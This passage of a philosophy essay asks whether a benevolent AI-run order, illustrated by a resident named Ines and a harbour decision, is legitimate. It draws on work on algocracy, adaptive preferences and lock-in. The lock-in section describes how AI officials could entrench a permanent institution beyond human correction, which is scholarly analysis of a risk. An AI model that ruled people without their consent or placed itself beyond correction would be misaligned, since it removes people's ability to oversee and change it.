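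An AI ruler could publish exactly how it weighed everyone's interests. Rost replies that people might be unable to tell whether it had treated them as equals, even if it had. In the harbour case they probably could tell, but they might still disagree with the weighing. Suppose the systems gave every household the same weight. A newcomer might find this fair, while a family that had fished from the harbour for five generations might think it ignored everything they stood to lose. In a town vote the family could easily lose, but its judgement about what was fair would have counted as much as the newcomer's. The systems treated that judgement as information about what the family wanted, then relied on their own judgement about what was fair.

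People have less reason to suspect the systems of a self-serving idea of fairness than they would human rulers, because the systems don't own houses behind the barrier. This weakens Christiano's case for insisting on a vote, but the plain test order still gives people's judgements about fairness no authority.

### Does opacity make rule by algorithm illegitimate?

The dispute over machines that people can't understand began with much humbler systems than these. Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses *algocracy* for government organised around computer algorithms. He is thinking of software that picks taxpayers to audit, and sets aside machines that seize power. He argues:

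1. Legitimate decision procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms leaves people less scope for either.
3. So this reliance threatens the legitimacy of our procedures.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where software puts each item wherever there is space, so very different products end up side by side. Workers know the aim is efficiency, but they can't find anything until the software plots a route for them. Danaher thinks such a rough understanding isn't enough when a system has coercive power over citizens. Telling someone that tax software is good at catching cheats does not treat her as a moral equal. She must be able to examine and criticise the factors it uses, though she need not understand every detail.

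He doesn't conclude that we should get rid of such systems. They could help an understaffed tax office catch more evasion, and a carefully built one might be less biased than the officials it replaced. He thinks we have to weigh these benefits against the loss of participation and understanding.

In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had to do something similar with COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely an offender is to commit another crime. As Rost describes the case, the court allowed judges to use the program when sentencing, but required warnings about its limits and did not let it determine the sentence. COMPAS was a simple statistical model, so it was opaque only because its maker kept its workings a trade secret.

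*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) argues that critics often call automated decisions illegitimate without drawing on what political philosophers have written about legitimacy. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (Volkov, 2025) finds Danaher's argument too simple. Volkov accepts that opacity can make a government illegitimate, but only because it leads the government to violate its obligations and the public's rights. Algorithms don't seem to be bound by these obligations and rights in the relevant sense. Volkov concludes that critics of algocracy, or government by algorithm, need a new explanation of what is wrong with it, not that algocracy is legitimate.

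The reply has some force. A minister who hides her reasons for closing a hospital has failed in a duty to the public, but nobody is owed an explanation when a storm closes it. But a storm has no authority over anyone either. If the AI systems can't owe Ines anything, it is hard to see how they could have a right to rule her, since we normally expect anyone with that right to answer for how they use it. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) similarly argues that language models shouldn't replace voting, partly because they bear no moral responsibility for their output and so people can't meaningfully hold them accountable. Volkov's point may therefore show that the systems haven't failed in a duty to Ines, but also cast doubt on whether they can have legitimate authority at all.

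Ines understood the decision but had no part in it, so opacity is not the main problem in the test order. Anyone who calls the order illegitimate on Danaher's grounds has to defend the demand for participation without appealing to opacity.

### One vote among a million

A defender of the order can answer that democracy hardly gives Ines a say in the decision either. A reader of Forethought's newsletter commented that the vast majority of people already have no real political power, and that they could plausibly live freer lives than ours under a benevolent emperor.

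The arithmetic supports this. Suppose Ines and a million other people vote on the harbour. Her vote decides the result only if the others split exactly evenly. If each of them is equally likely to vote either way, the chance of this is about

√(2 / π*N*), where *N* is the number of other voters.

For a million voters, this is about 1 in 1,250. If each of the others instead has a 51 per cent chance of voting for the barrier, its expected lead is 20,000 votes, while random variation typically shifts the lead by only about a thousand. The chance of an exact tie then falls to roughly 1 in 10<sup>90</sup>.

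In real life Ines wouldn't know exactly how the town leaned. If she thought every level of support between 45 and 55 per cent was equally likely, her chance of deciding the vote would be about 1 in 100,000. In Variant A's worldwide ballot, with eight billion other voters, her chance would be about 1 in 112,000 if opinion were perfectly balanced, and practically nil otherwise.

If the barrier would save forty thousand homes, even a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding the vote is worth four-tenths of a home on average, which is a good reason to vote. But this reason depends entirely on getting the right result, and the systems are better at finding it.

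So if co-authorship meant individual influence over large decisions, Ines would have almost as little of it in a large democracy as under the test order. But on a small committee with twenty other members, each equally likely to vote either way, she would have the deciding vote about 18 per cent of the time. This is one reason to take Mill's local offices seriously, but it does not explain what anyone gains from a share in governing a city or a planet.

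### Equal standing, joint action and authorisation

Laws that denied women the vote treated their judgement as worth less than men's. That was an insult however little difference one vote made, and the women who campaigned for the vote were not mainly after a tiny chance of breaking a tie. Perhaps having a say matters because it gives people equal standing.

In *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, Wielinga and Buijsman (2024) use a similar idea to argue that people should have a say in the AI systems that affect them. They think developers can relate to those people as equals only by listening to them. They cite an experiment by Lee and colleagues on an algorithm that divided goods within a group. Explaining how the algorithm worked didn't make people think it was fairer, but letting the groups discuss and change the division did, even though 80 per cent of the groups changed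 nothing.

Wielinga and Buijsman think being heard probably made the difference, but they admit that people may simply have discovered that no better division was available. Ines already knows that there is no better plan for the harbour, so if this discovery explains the result, the experiment gives her no reason to want a say. If being heard explains it, the experiment suggests that she would find the decision fairer if her town had the power to change it, even if the town then left the plan as it was.

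Appeals to equal standing don't easily explain what is wrong with the test order, however, because Kolodny's point about inferiority applies here too. When nobody has a vote, no person ranks below any other. The critic would have to show that ranking below the systems is insulting to people. Some people would feel insulted, but most of us don't mind that a calculator's arithmetic counts for more than ours. Equality is a strong reason to include everyone in a vote, but a weaker reason to hold one at all.

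*Joint action* better explains how people can help decide their future. One singer in a chorus of two hundred makes no audible difference, but she can truthfully say that she and the others sang Verdi's *Requiem*. The audience might have preferred a flawless recording, but then the chorus would not have sung. Similarly, a city of a million people can decide something together even though no single vote changes the result.

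This explains why it wouldn't be enough for the systems to predict what people want and then do it. Even if they forecast the town's vote perfectly, the town would not have made the decision. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* considers a government that learns its citizens' wishes from AI summaries, and objects that this would not give them an equal share in collective control. Engelsberg Ideas' *The classical key to the AI revolution* also stresses that democracy is a process in which citizens decide and act together, and answer for what they do.

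Joint action also gives Donahue's objection a firmer basis, since a people can have a moral record only if it has done things together. The idea fits the losers of a vote less well, because someone who voted against closing the harbour did not close it in the way a singer sings the *Requiem*. The best answer is that she took part in deciding, even though she didn't get the decision she wanted, but she shares in the closure less fully than a singer shares in the performance.

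Joint action also doesn't require people to decide everything. Rost notes that communities may legitimately prefer to govern themselves in matters that mainly affect them, even if a higher authority would do it better. Ines's town could decide the future of its theatre and parks while the systems ran the hospitals. The harbour falls in between, because it is part of the town's life and also where the sea would come in. The argument therefore supports leaving people some decisions that matter. The plain test order could do this for a while, but the systems could take those decisions back at any time.

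A third possibility is that people need not make decisions themselves if they have *authorised* whoever makes them. A patient under anaesthetic decides nothing, but she has agreed to the operation. This would explain how a government can make thousands of decisions that most citizens never hear about and still act in their name. In variant A, people can renew the systems' authority every ten years, whereas in variant B only the founders granted it.

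Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, explain why a ruler might need authorisation. Reasonable people disagree about values, and we don't know who is right, or even whether there is a single right answer. So nobody can justify imposing a set of values on others just by showing that it is correct. Democratic approaches try to provide the missing justification by giving everyone affected a say. Steingrüber and Baum are unsure this works, and suspect that we may need to combine expert judgement with public participation.

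If they are right about the gap, systems that could prove their values correct would not need anyone's permission. Estlund disagrees. Much as Darwall argued about the gifted accountant, he thinks expertise alone does not entitle anyone to be the boss, and a proof would only make the systems better experts. But the accountant's client risks only her own money, whereas the harbour decision puts other people's homes at risk.

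The arithmetic is also a problem for authorisation. A patient can refuse her own operation, but Ines can refuse the systems only jointly with a million other voters, so political authorisation is another thing that people do together. Variant A lets them do this once every ten years, when they can dismiss the systems but not choose what their society does. To be co-authors in any fuller sense, they would also need to settle some important questions themselves. The most suitable are those on which everyone accepts the systems' forecasts but still disagrees about what matters.

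## The case that an order must stay open to correction

People who disagree about what matters may be mistaken about it, and so may the systems that rule them, even if those systems have kind intentions and make accurate forecasts. Suppose the systems in Ines's town forbid people to alter their own minds, because early attempts ended badly. The ban prevents accidents, but it also closes off kinds of joy and understanding that nobody has yet experienced. Ines doesn't miss them, just as people who had never heard music would not miss the cello. If the ban is a mistake, hospital records won't show it, and nobody could lift the ban under the test order.

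Some philosophers would object to the test order mainly for this reason. They care less about who rules than about whether anyone can find and correct the mistakes a society starts with, and they think a contented society could have very large ones.

### Measuring a future by gambles

In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that such hidden mistakes can occur. They take the best feasible future to be roughly what humanity would get in the luckiest one case out of ten thousand. They call a future *mostly great* if it has at least half the value of that one, and a *eutopia* if it has at least 90 per cent.

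They define these percentages using gambles. Near-term extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1. Any other future scores *p* if having it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a chance *p* of the best feasible future and extinction otherwise. If Ines's world is as good as a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 per cent chance of extinction, its value is 0.3.

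So it is a bold claim that a delightful world falls far short. Anyone who scores the common-sense utopia below 0.1 must think that a 10 per cent chance of the best future, with a 90 per cent chance of extinction, is better than the utopia for certain. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their intuitions strongly favour the utopia, but conclude that those intuitions are mistaken. They don't think this commits anyone to taking the gamble, since it may be very wrong to risk other people's lives this way.

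The scale also requires that we can rank any two futures, which Moorhouse and MacAskill call "a very substantive assumption". A republican may refuse to say how many cured tumours would make up for the loss of a vote, in which case the test order may have no score for them.

### Flaws that nobody would notice

The common-sense utopia sounds as if it has everything, but its description leaves a lot open. Moorhouse and MacAskill list many ways in which it could still go wrong, including these:

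- It may be far too small. A galaxy of flourishing lives could be worth billions of times more than one solar system, yet people who are already happy have little reason to want a larger population.
- It may treat digital minds badly. Owning a mind could be wrong even if the mind enjoys its work. Giving such minds full voting rights could also be a mistake if human values have some special importance, because digital minds might soon outnumber human voters.
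- It may follow the wrong theory of welfare. People might fill the world with blissful beings who never learn or choose anything. Or, if only experience counts, they might spend on learning and friendship what could have produced much more bliss.
- It may ban the most valuable things because they seem unnatural or likely to upset the order, as the ban on altering minds might.
- Its people may lead almost identical lives, which would be a great loss if variety matters.

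Caution doesn't solve the problem, because there is often no safe option. For example, leaving other star systems untouched would be the only right course on some environmentalist views, but on other views it would waste nearly everything.

If a future's value is the *product* of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, a single flaw could ruin it. A world that scores 80 per cent on each of six factors has only 0.8<sup>6</sup>, or about 26 per cent, of the possible value. One very low score does even more damage. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, which average 0.78 but multiply to 0.021. They compare this to a person who has good friends, work and health but suffers from severe depression.

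They also imagine five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The average future would then reach about 3 per cent of the maximum, and a future better than three-quarters of the others would reach only 3.4 per cent.

### Do the factors multiply?

The result depends heavily on how we combine the scores. If we average the six scores of 80 per cent instead of multiplying them, the same world has 80 per cent of the possible value and counts as mostly great.

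Multiplication makes sense for some pairs of factors. If nobody in a galaxy feels anything, adding more inhabitants adds no happiness. It makes less sense for happiness and diversity, because it implies that a world of happy clones with no diversity is worth no more than an empty one. Most of us would think the clones' happiness was worth something. Moorhouse and MacAskill offer multiplication only as a model, and their examples make it plausible for some goods but don't show that it holds in general.

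The factors may not be independent either. A society that reasons well about digital minds will probably also reason well about population. In the discussion of *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, Moorhouse points out that correlation between the factors can greatly raise a future's expected value without improving the average score on any of them. If the five random factors always rose and fell together, the average future would reach about 17 per cent of the maximum instead of 3 per cent.

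Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, raised a different problem in the same discussion. If value depends on many fragile factors, fixing one leaves all the others wrong. A society might increase its value tenfold and still have only a billionth of what was possible. MacAskill replied that this would be true with a hundred factors but perhaps not with five. Shulman's point suggests that openness to correction is worth much more in a society that tends to get many things right together than in one that can only fix its mistakes one at a time.

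Moorhouse and MacAskill also make an argument that doesn't depend on multiplication. Some moral views hold that value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. On such a view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of what was possible, because 20 billion galaxies are within reach. Other views put a ceiling on value, but many of them are also hard to satisfy. If they count good and bad separately, a civilisation spread across all those galaxies might fail to be mostly great because it used one part in 10<sup>22</sup> of its resources badly. Moorhouse and MacAskill find only one narrow type of view that is easy to satisfy. It subtracts the bad from the good and then applies a low ceiling. They think it implausible because a tiny change in the balance could turn a world no better than extinction into a eutopia.

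This argument shows how far apart reasonable moral views are, though it has little to do with who governs. In one of the essay's illustrations, the common-sense utopia scores 0.0001 on a view that sets no ceiling on value and 0.8 on two views that do. Whichever view a society starts with, that view has a fair chance of being badly wrong.

### How an order could become permanent

*Lock-in* is a state in which people can no longer change a society's values or rulers. In his book *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill compares society to molten glass, which people can shape while it is hot but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) quotes this comparison and calls the claims behind it contentious, including the claim that history tends to move from flexibility to rigidity.

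Rulers who wanted permanence have so far failed to get it. Hitler's Reich, which was meant to last a thousand years, lasted twelve. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that AI able to do everything people can do would change this. Governments have fallen because foreigners intervened, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or their own supporters rebelled. A world government would have no foreign rivals. Its AI officials would not age and, if they reliably shared its aims, would not join a coup.

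A permanent institution would need to do three things:

1. *Preserve its values.* The founders could store entire AI minds that understood what the founders wanted and could apply it to new cases. Copies in many places would protect against damage. If three copies each had an independent 1 per cent chance of error on some point, the chance that most of them were wrong would be about 1 in 3,400.
2. *Keep its officials faithful.* Faced with a difficult question, the institution could start up a fresh copy of an original mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement. It could also test its officials constantly and have them check one another.
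3. *Stop anyone from interfering.* With unrivalled wealth and military power, it could watch for people who were building dangerous weapons or a rival institution.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution like this could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. They claim that it is feasible, not that anyone is likely to build it. They are less certain about the second step than about the others, because they can't rule out every way an AI system's values might drift.

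These methods would preserve the founders' mistakes as faithfully as their wisdom. If the original minds were wrong to support the ban on altering minds, every new copy would support it too, and comparing copies would not reveal the error. A very cautious institution might halt progress in philosophy in case a new argument changed its values.

Permanence can also be useful, for instance to protect basic rights. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that an institution could resist every kind of change except a few that people had endorsed, such as voting or moral reflection. Variant A, where people can vote the systems out, is a little like this. The plain test order makes its rulers permanent, but its description leaves open whether they keep revising their moral views. If they do, they might eventually lift the ban themselves.

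### The long reflection and viatopia

Ord and MacAskill have proposed that humanity should make itself safe, then spend a long time working out what a good future would be, before doing anything irreversible. They call this the *long reflection*, and MacAskill has written that it could be worth spending many centuries on.

MacAskill now treats it as one version of a broader idea, viatopia. His essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) uses the term to mean a stage from which a society is likely to go on to a near-best future. MacAskill thinks a society can put itself in a good position without knowing where it should end up, just as a teenager who doesn't know what to do with her life can still see that a good education will keep her options open.

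He prefers this to designing a perfect society, since past generations' utopias often look dreadful to their descendants. He also contrasts it with solving the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees much to like in this approach but doubts we can use it to decide which problems to put first when AI creates many at once. It doesn't settle, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for thought.

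A viatopia might have material abundance, scientific knowledge, peace and very little risk of catastrophe. It would also keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win. The test order could do very well on abundance, knowledge, peace and safety. But even if Ines persuaded every person alive that the ban was wrong, it would stay unless the systems agreed.

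### Markets and elections as ways to correct mistakes

In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), the philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib argue that we already have good institutions for dealing with an uncertain future, namely markets under democratic government. They defend these institutions even for a future with advanced AI and settlements in space, and compare today's pessimists to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism but didn't foresee how elections and economic growth would produce the modern welfare state.

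Democracy corrects mistakes because voters can remove bad rulers without bloodshed and reverse bad policies. Voters only need to notice when things are going badly, not know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib expect this ability to correct mistakes to matter more in future, because we will be less certain which policies are right and very long-lived rulers could keep bad policies in place for longer.

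Markets also reveal how much people value things. People often can't say this until they have to choose between one thing and another at a price, so a planner can't find out just by asking. Goldstein and Salib add that under ideal conditions a competitive market leaves no way to make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. Even a perfect AI planner could not improve on this result, though it might achieve it more cheaply. This argument doesn't apply to Ines's harbour, because a flood barrier protects everyone behind it whether or not they pay, and markets supply such things badly. Goldstein and Salib would leave the barrier to a democratic government.

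Goldstein and Salib criticise the long reflection because a free society keeps changing while people think. At 3 per cent growth a year, an economy becomes more than 350 times larger in two centuries, so a society that wanted to reflect before such a change would have to prevent growth. An AI system might do centuries of reflection in an hour, but people would then have to choose between obeying its conclusions and treating them as one more contribution to public debate. Goldstein and Salib prefer debate, though they suspect the AI might struggle to persuade anyone.

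Their objection to viatopia concerns its formal definition, which requires a viatopia's expected value to be at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. Suppose a small group with good values could seize power and would have a 20 per cent chance of creating a viatopia worth 50 per cent of that best future. If failure is worth nothing, the plan has an expected value of 0.2 × 50, or 10 per cent. A liberal society certain to reach 45 per cent would be a much better choice, but it would not count as a viatopia.

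This is a good objection to anyone who cares only about crossing the threshold. But in the *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse says that nobody should always do whatever makes a great future most likely. He treats aiming for great futures as a rule of thumb for increasing expected value, and thinks that concentrating power looks bad whether people aim high or try to improve things gradually. Goldstein and Salib also acknowledge that MacAskill's practical proposals are mostly liberal ones, such as guarding against coups that use AI.

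Goldstein and Salib are less worried than MacAskill about lock-in. They point out that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a single institution with unrivalled power, which has never existed, and that elections, rights and the separation of powers help prevent one from forming. This is a good reason not to create the test order, but it doesn't help people who already live in it. They also argue that markets can serve people well even if nobody's values improve, though they admit lock-in is more worrying if welfare depends on objective goods and not just on what people want.

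The main weakness in their case is that voters may not notice a diagnostic failure. Nobody in Ines's town can see what has been lost through the ban on altering minds, whereas everyone would notice a famine. Liberal societies have sometimes recognised wrongs that earlier generations took for granted, such as slavery and the exclusion of women from voting, but this took a long time even though many of the victims could protest. Moorhouse and MacAskill think today's societies still tolerate a moral catastrophe in the treatment of tens of billions of farmed animals a year, and these animals can't vote or buy anything.

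People might find hidden mistakes by trying different ways of life. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* takes this idea from Mill, who thought that "experiments in living" show people which lives are worth having. If one town lifted the ban and its people thrived, others would have evidence no theorist could have given them. Ines can experiment with how she spends her mornings, but her town can't try a different law. The paper argues against MacAskill that people have to discover the best future together and that no theorist can derive it. MacAskill would accept part of this, since he wants a viatopia to keep many futures open.

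AI could also damage the institutions that are supposed to correct it. In *Liberalism Forever*, a Forethought interview about their paper, Goldstein and Salib grant that autocracy may become more competitive, because a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need human supporters. In another Forethought interview, the economist Sam Hammond discusses attacks that would overwhelm courts and regulators with work. People might then keep the right to appeal but wait years for a hearing.

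### When correction is worth its cost

Suppose a fixed order has a 30 per cent chance of starting with an error that halves its value. If an order with no error is worth 100, the fixed order's expected value is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 50 = 85.

A correctable order starts with the same risk of error but repairs four errors in five. That leaves a 6 per cent chance of a lasting error, which takes 3 points off the expected score. Elections, appeals and delays take off another 5, leaving 92. But if the chance of an initial error is only 5 per cent, the fixed order does better, with an expected score of 97.5 compared with 94.5 for the correctable one.

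In general, if *e* is the chance of an initial error, *r* the share of errors that people repair, *L* the loss from an error and *c* the running cost, correction is worth having when

*e* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

With these figures, the two orders are equally good when the chance of error is one in eight.

People may also "correct" something that was right. Let *f* be the chance that they do this when there was no error, and suppose it costs as much as a real error. Correction is then worth having when

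*e* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *e*) × *f* × *L*.

If *f* is 10 per cent, the correctable order does better only when the chance of an initial error is above about 22 per cent.

| Chance of an initial error | Fixed order | Correctable order | Correctable order with a 10% chance of a false correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 85 | 92 | 88.5 |
| 12.5% | 93.75 | 93.75 | 89.4 |
| 5% | 97.5 | 94.5 | 89.75 |

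With a 30 per cent chance of error, the correctable order loses its advantage when *f* reaches 20 per cent. This calculation may be too harsh on the correctable order, because people who can change things can often undo a bad change later. But they couldn't undo the deaths if Ines's town voted down the barrier and a storm drowned two hundred people.

The most doubtful figure is the repair rate. Four in five might be reasonable for mistakes that cause visible harm, but perhaps not for hidden ones. Even with a 30 per cent chance of error and no false corrections, the correctable order has to repair at least a third of its errors to beat the fixed one. If people found only one hidden error in ten, its expected value would be 81.5, against 85 for the fixed order. So the case for openness depends on people having some way to discover mistakes that cause no visible harm.

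But an error might destroy more than half of a future's value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think some errors could destroy 99 per cent of it. In that case, the power to repair four in five such errors would, on average, save more value than it gave up whenever the chance of error was above about 6 per cent, again leaving out false corrections.

### A ruler that needs no correcting

In these calculations, contestability is valuable only for the losses it prevents, just as a smoke alarm is useful only in a building that could catch fire. If the systems were certain to be right about values as well as facts, someone who cares only about correcting mistakes would have no objection to the test order, but a republican such as Pettit would object as strongly as before.

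Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that a society run by AI systems could reach a near-best future if those systems arrived at the right moral view and acted on it. But the rulers in the test order are guaranteed only to be capable and well-meaning, so they could still be sincerely mistaken about whether people should alter their minds.

People would have reason to keep the alarm even under a perfectly reliable ruler if they couldn't tell it was reliable. An interview for Forethought discusses whether people could recognise an AI system that was better at philosophy than any human, since it is hard to judge work beyond one's own level. If people rejected every system whose moral conclusions seemed weird, they might lock in something mediocre. Judges in a slaveholding society might have used the same test to reject a system that called for abolition. Goldstein and Salib conclude that policy can't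 assume a perfect AI overlord.

The corrections don't have to come from people, either. The systems might critique one another's decisions, run small trials and revise their own decisions more readily than any parliament. Ines's letters would then be useful only if they gave the systems new information, and her objection to the barrier did not. The best reason to involve people is that they might notice mistakes that similar AI systems all share.

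But people are good at noticing their rulers' mistakes only if they can think differently from their rulers. In variant C, the order shapes what people want, so the systems shape the people who would have to notice the systems' mistakes. If the ban on altering minds were wrong, Ines's neighbours might still vote unanimously to keep it, because they had learned at school that nobody sensible would want anything else.

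## Whether the approval of those who live under it settles the matter

If Ines's neighbours voted unanimously to keep the ban, many of us would feel that critics should stop objecting. The test order raises the same issue on a larger scale. Its people are content with it, so on what grounds can anyone call it a failure?

How much approval settles depends on what one thinks makes an order successful. If people's lives go well when they get what they want, their approval comes close to settling the matter. For republicans, who think freedom means having no master, it settles very little, because a slave who adores his owner is still a slave. Someone who worries about hidden mistakes will treat approval as evidence and ask how reliable it is.

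### Taking contented people at their word

Ines knows more about her life than any philosopher does, including what the harbour meant to her and how her days feel. A critic who tells her that something is missing needs a good reason. Critics of the order dislike rulers who think they know better than the people they rule, and anyone who dismisses the judgement of an entire contented world seems to make the same mistake.

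Mustapha Mond, a Controller of the World State in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, makes this defence when a visitor who grew up outside the State complains that easy pleasures have degraded its citizens. "Degrade him from what position?" Mond asks. He argues that the citizen is perfect as a happy, hard-working consumer, and that only someone who brought in a different standard could call him degraded. Anyone accused of a diagnostic failure could likewise reply that the accusation depends on an outside standard.

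But the charge of paternalism is weaker than it sounds, because paternalism involves interfering with people's choices. A doctor can tell a smoker that cigarettes are bad for him without taking them away. Similarly, a critic could think the test order is a failure and still believe that nobody has a right to force its people out of it.

Deferring to the inhabitants also doesn't help people who are still deciding whether to build such an order, since it has no inhabitants yet. If people would come to like whichever future they got, we can't use their later approval to choose between futures.

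### Sour grapes

In La Fontaine's fable, a starving fox sees ripe grapes at the top of a trellis, can't reach them, and decides that they are too green. *Sour grapes* (Elster, 2016; first published in 1983) uses the fox to challenge utilitarians. The fox says he loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so his opinion hardly justifies keeping them from him.

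Elster distinguishes these adaptive preferences from similar changes that come from learning, deliberate self-training or manipulation. A man who moves to the city and comes to like it may have learned something about cities, but if he would prefer the country again as soon as he returned there, he has probably just adapted. A Stoic deliberately trains himself to want only what he can get, whereas the fox changes his mind without realizing it. In manipulation, someone else shapes the person's preferences.

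The plain test order could produce sour grapes without any manipulation. Ines's friends may drop the subject of the harbour after ten minutes because it would hurt to go on wanting something they can't keep. Elster doubted that human rulers could deliberately make people content with little, and thought that subjects mostly make themselves content because frustration is hard to bear. The systems in variant C, where the order shapes what people come to want, might be able to do what he doubted human rulers could.

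Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution. He supposes that people in Britain preferred their old way of life before it and their new one after it, but that the new life gave them so many new wants that they ended up more frustrated. Judging only by people's preferences gives opposite answers depending on whether we use those they had before or after the change. Judging by total satisfaction implies that Britain should have stayed as it was. Elster found this unacceptable because he thought a gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a loss of satisfaction. A utilitarian can reply that he assumed what he needed to prove.

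The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to the study of poverty. She met women in a dry part of Andhra Pradesh, in India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable clean water. Until a government programme reached them, they had apparently not thought of their conditions as unhealthy. Nussbaum concluded that we can't find out how people are doing just by asking whether they are satisfied. She instead judges by a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, including being in good health and taking part in the political choices that govern one's life.

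By Nussbaum's list, the test order fails whatever Ines thinks of it. But while a doctor could show that hunger was harming the women in Andhra Pradesh, nobody could show in the same way that Ines is suffering from the lack of a vote. The case against her order depends on Nussbaum's inclusion of political participation, which the order's defenders dispute.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women's empowerment, warns that outsiders easily misuse the idea that people adapt their preferences to deprivation. A woman who lets her husband eat first may not believe that she deserves less. She may be keeping the peace in a household that she can't afford to leave, and anyone who says she has no mind of her own misreads and insults her. Khader would apply the idea only to preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, formed in conditions bad for flourishing, and would probably change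 in better ones. She wants outsiders to find this out by talking with the people concerned.

Ines's contentment doesn't fit this description unless self-government is part of basic flourishing, since her living conditions are otherwise excellent. She may simply think her health and safety are worth losing a harbour and a say in such things.

Adapting can also be wise. If Ines comes to love swimming in a pool after the harbour closes, nobody should tell her that her pleasure is fake. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, notes that few writers would disregard adaptive preferences altogether. *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many of them are fully rational, and separates the good from the bad by how the person herself appraises them. By that test, Ines decides whether her new preference is a good one, provided that her appraisal is really her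 own.

### Tocqueville's guardians and Huxley's bottles

The French politician and historian Alexis de Tocqueville described contented subjects long before anyone worried about AI. In *Democracy in America*, he feared that democratic nations would get guardians rather than tyrants, and he imagined a power above the citizens that was "absolute, minute, regular, provident, and mild". It would keep them safe, foresee their needs and manage their main concerns. It would resemble a parent, except that it would try to keep its subjects in childhood for good instead of preparing them for adulthood. It would rarely force anyone to do anything, but its many small rules would gradually wear away people's ability to run their own lives.

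Tocqueville thought that people might welcome a government that met their every need, and that elections would not cure their dependence on it. Citizens would leave that dependence just long enough to choose a master, then return to it. He still greatly preferred elected guardians to unelected ones, because a person who obeys an elected ruler can at least imagine that he is obeying himself. But he expected people who had given up managing their own affairs to choose their rulers badly.

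This adds to the worry that people in variant A might never dare to vote the systems out. An overwhelming vote to keep them might show only that voters had forgotten how to do without them.

The plain test order may escape part of Tocqueville's criticism. He was inclined to think that freedom matters more in small things than in great ones, because interference in small things affects everyone every day. Ines decides small things for herself, such as her teaching, her friends and her mornings. Tocqueville also expected the elected version to collapse through its rulers' vices and its people's incompetence, but the systems have no such vices. The rest of his criticism is a prediction about people's character, much like Mill's, and it would be wrong about any people who stayed lively and independent in their private lives.

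Huxley's World State leaves much less to chance. It grows people in bottles, conditions them as children for their caste, and supplies a drug called soma for bad moods. In the novel, Mond boasts that people "get what they want, and they never want what they can't get". In a later foreword, Huxley described an efficient tyranny as one whose subjects need no coercion because they love their servitude.

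Huxley's novel differs from the test order more than people often suppose. Its rulers ban books, stunt the lower castes and exile people who think for themselves, so a critic can point to victims. None of this happens in Variant C, where the systems do not lie and people could read the novel at school.

In *Brave New World*, the Controllers cleared Cyprus and settled it with twenty-two thousand Alphas, members of the top caste, who were to govern themselves. Within six years they had a civil war, and after nineteen thousand of them had died, the survivors unanimously asked the Controllers to take over again. Their petition is limited evidence in favor of the Controllers' rule, even though the survivors, unlike other citizens, had tried self-government. The Controllers had filled the island with people whom they had conditioned to find ordinary work unbearable. The survivors had good reason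 to prefer the Controllers to that society, but they had learned very little about other ways in which people might govern themselves.

### Three tests of endorsement

Critics need some way of telling approval that counts from approval that doesn't. Three candidates bear on the test order:

- **Full information.** Would people still approve if they knew all the relevant facts, including how the order had influenced them?
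- **Real alternatives.** Could they have something else, and do they know it? Elster reasoned that if someone wants a thing, and is free both to have it and to refuse it, then necessity can't have shaped the want.
- **An acceptable history.** If they learned how they came to approve, would they accept it?

The variants do unevenly:

| Whose approval | Full information | Real alternatives | Acceptable history |
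|---|---|---|---|
| Voters in variant A | Probably passes | Passes if people could still govern themselves | Probably passes |
| Founders in variant B | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Ines in variant B | Probably passes | Fails | Probably passes |
| Citizens in variant C | Unclear | Fails | May pass, but the order trained the judges |

None of the tests is reliable. Someone who has never helped to run anything may not know what it is like, even with all the facts. Elster considered letting people try each way of life in turn, but he thought that a person who spent every second year in the countryside would choose with better information and have less character. In variant C, the schools could teach children all the facts and also teach them which ones to care about.

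Counting people's approval only when they have real alternatives would exclude some genuine approval. Ines never chose her mother tongue, yet nobody doubts that she loves its songs. The requirement would also admit approval that shouldn't count if whoever offers the alternatives can make them dreadful, as the Cypriot petition shows.

Asking whether people accept their history is problematic because that same history shaped the person who answers. *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (Colburn, 2011) discusses Marilyn Friedman's example of a wife who learned as a girl that she ought to want to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes but wishes she did. She might well be grateful for her upbringing if someone explained it to her.

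Every upbringing shapes what people want. Mond makes this point when he says that each of us goes through life inside a bottle, though some bottles are bigger than others. The critic who loves voting probably learned to love it at school. If schooling discredits the contentment of people in variant C, it seems to discredit the critic's discontent too.

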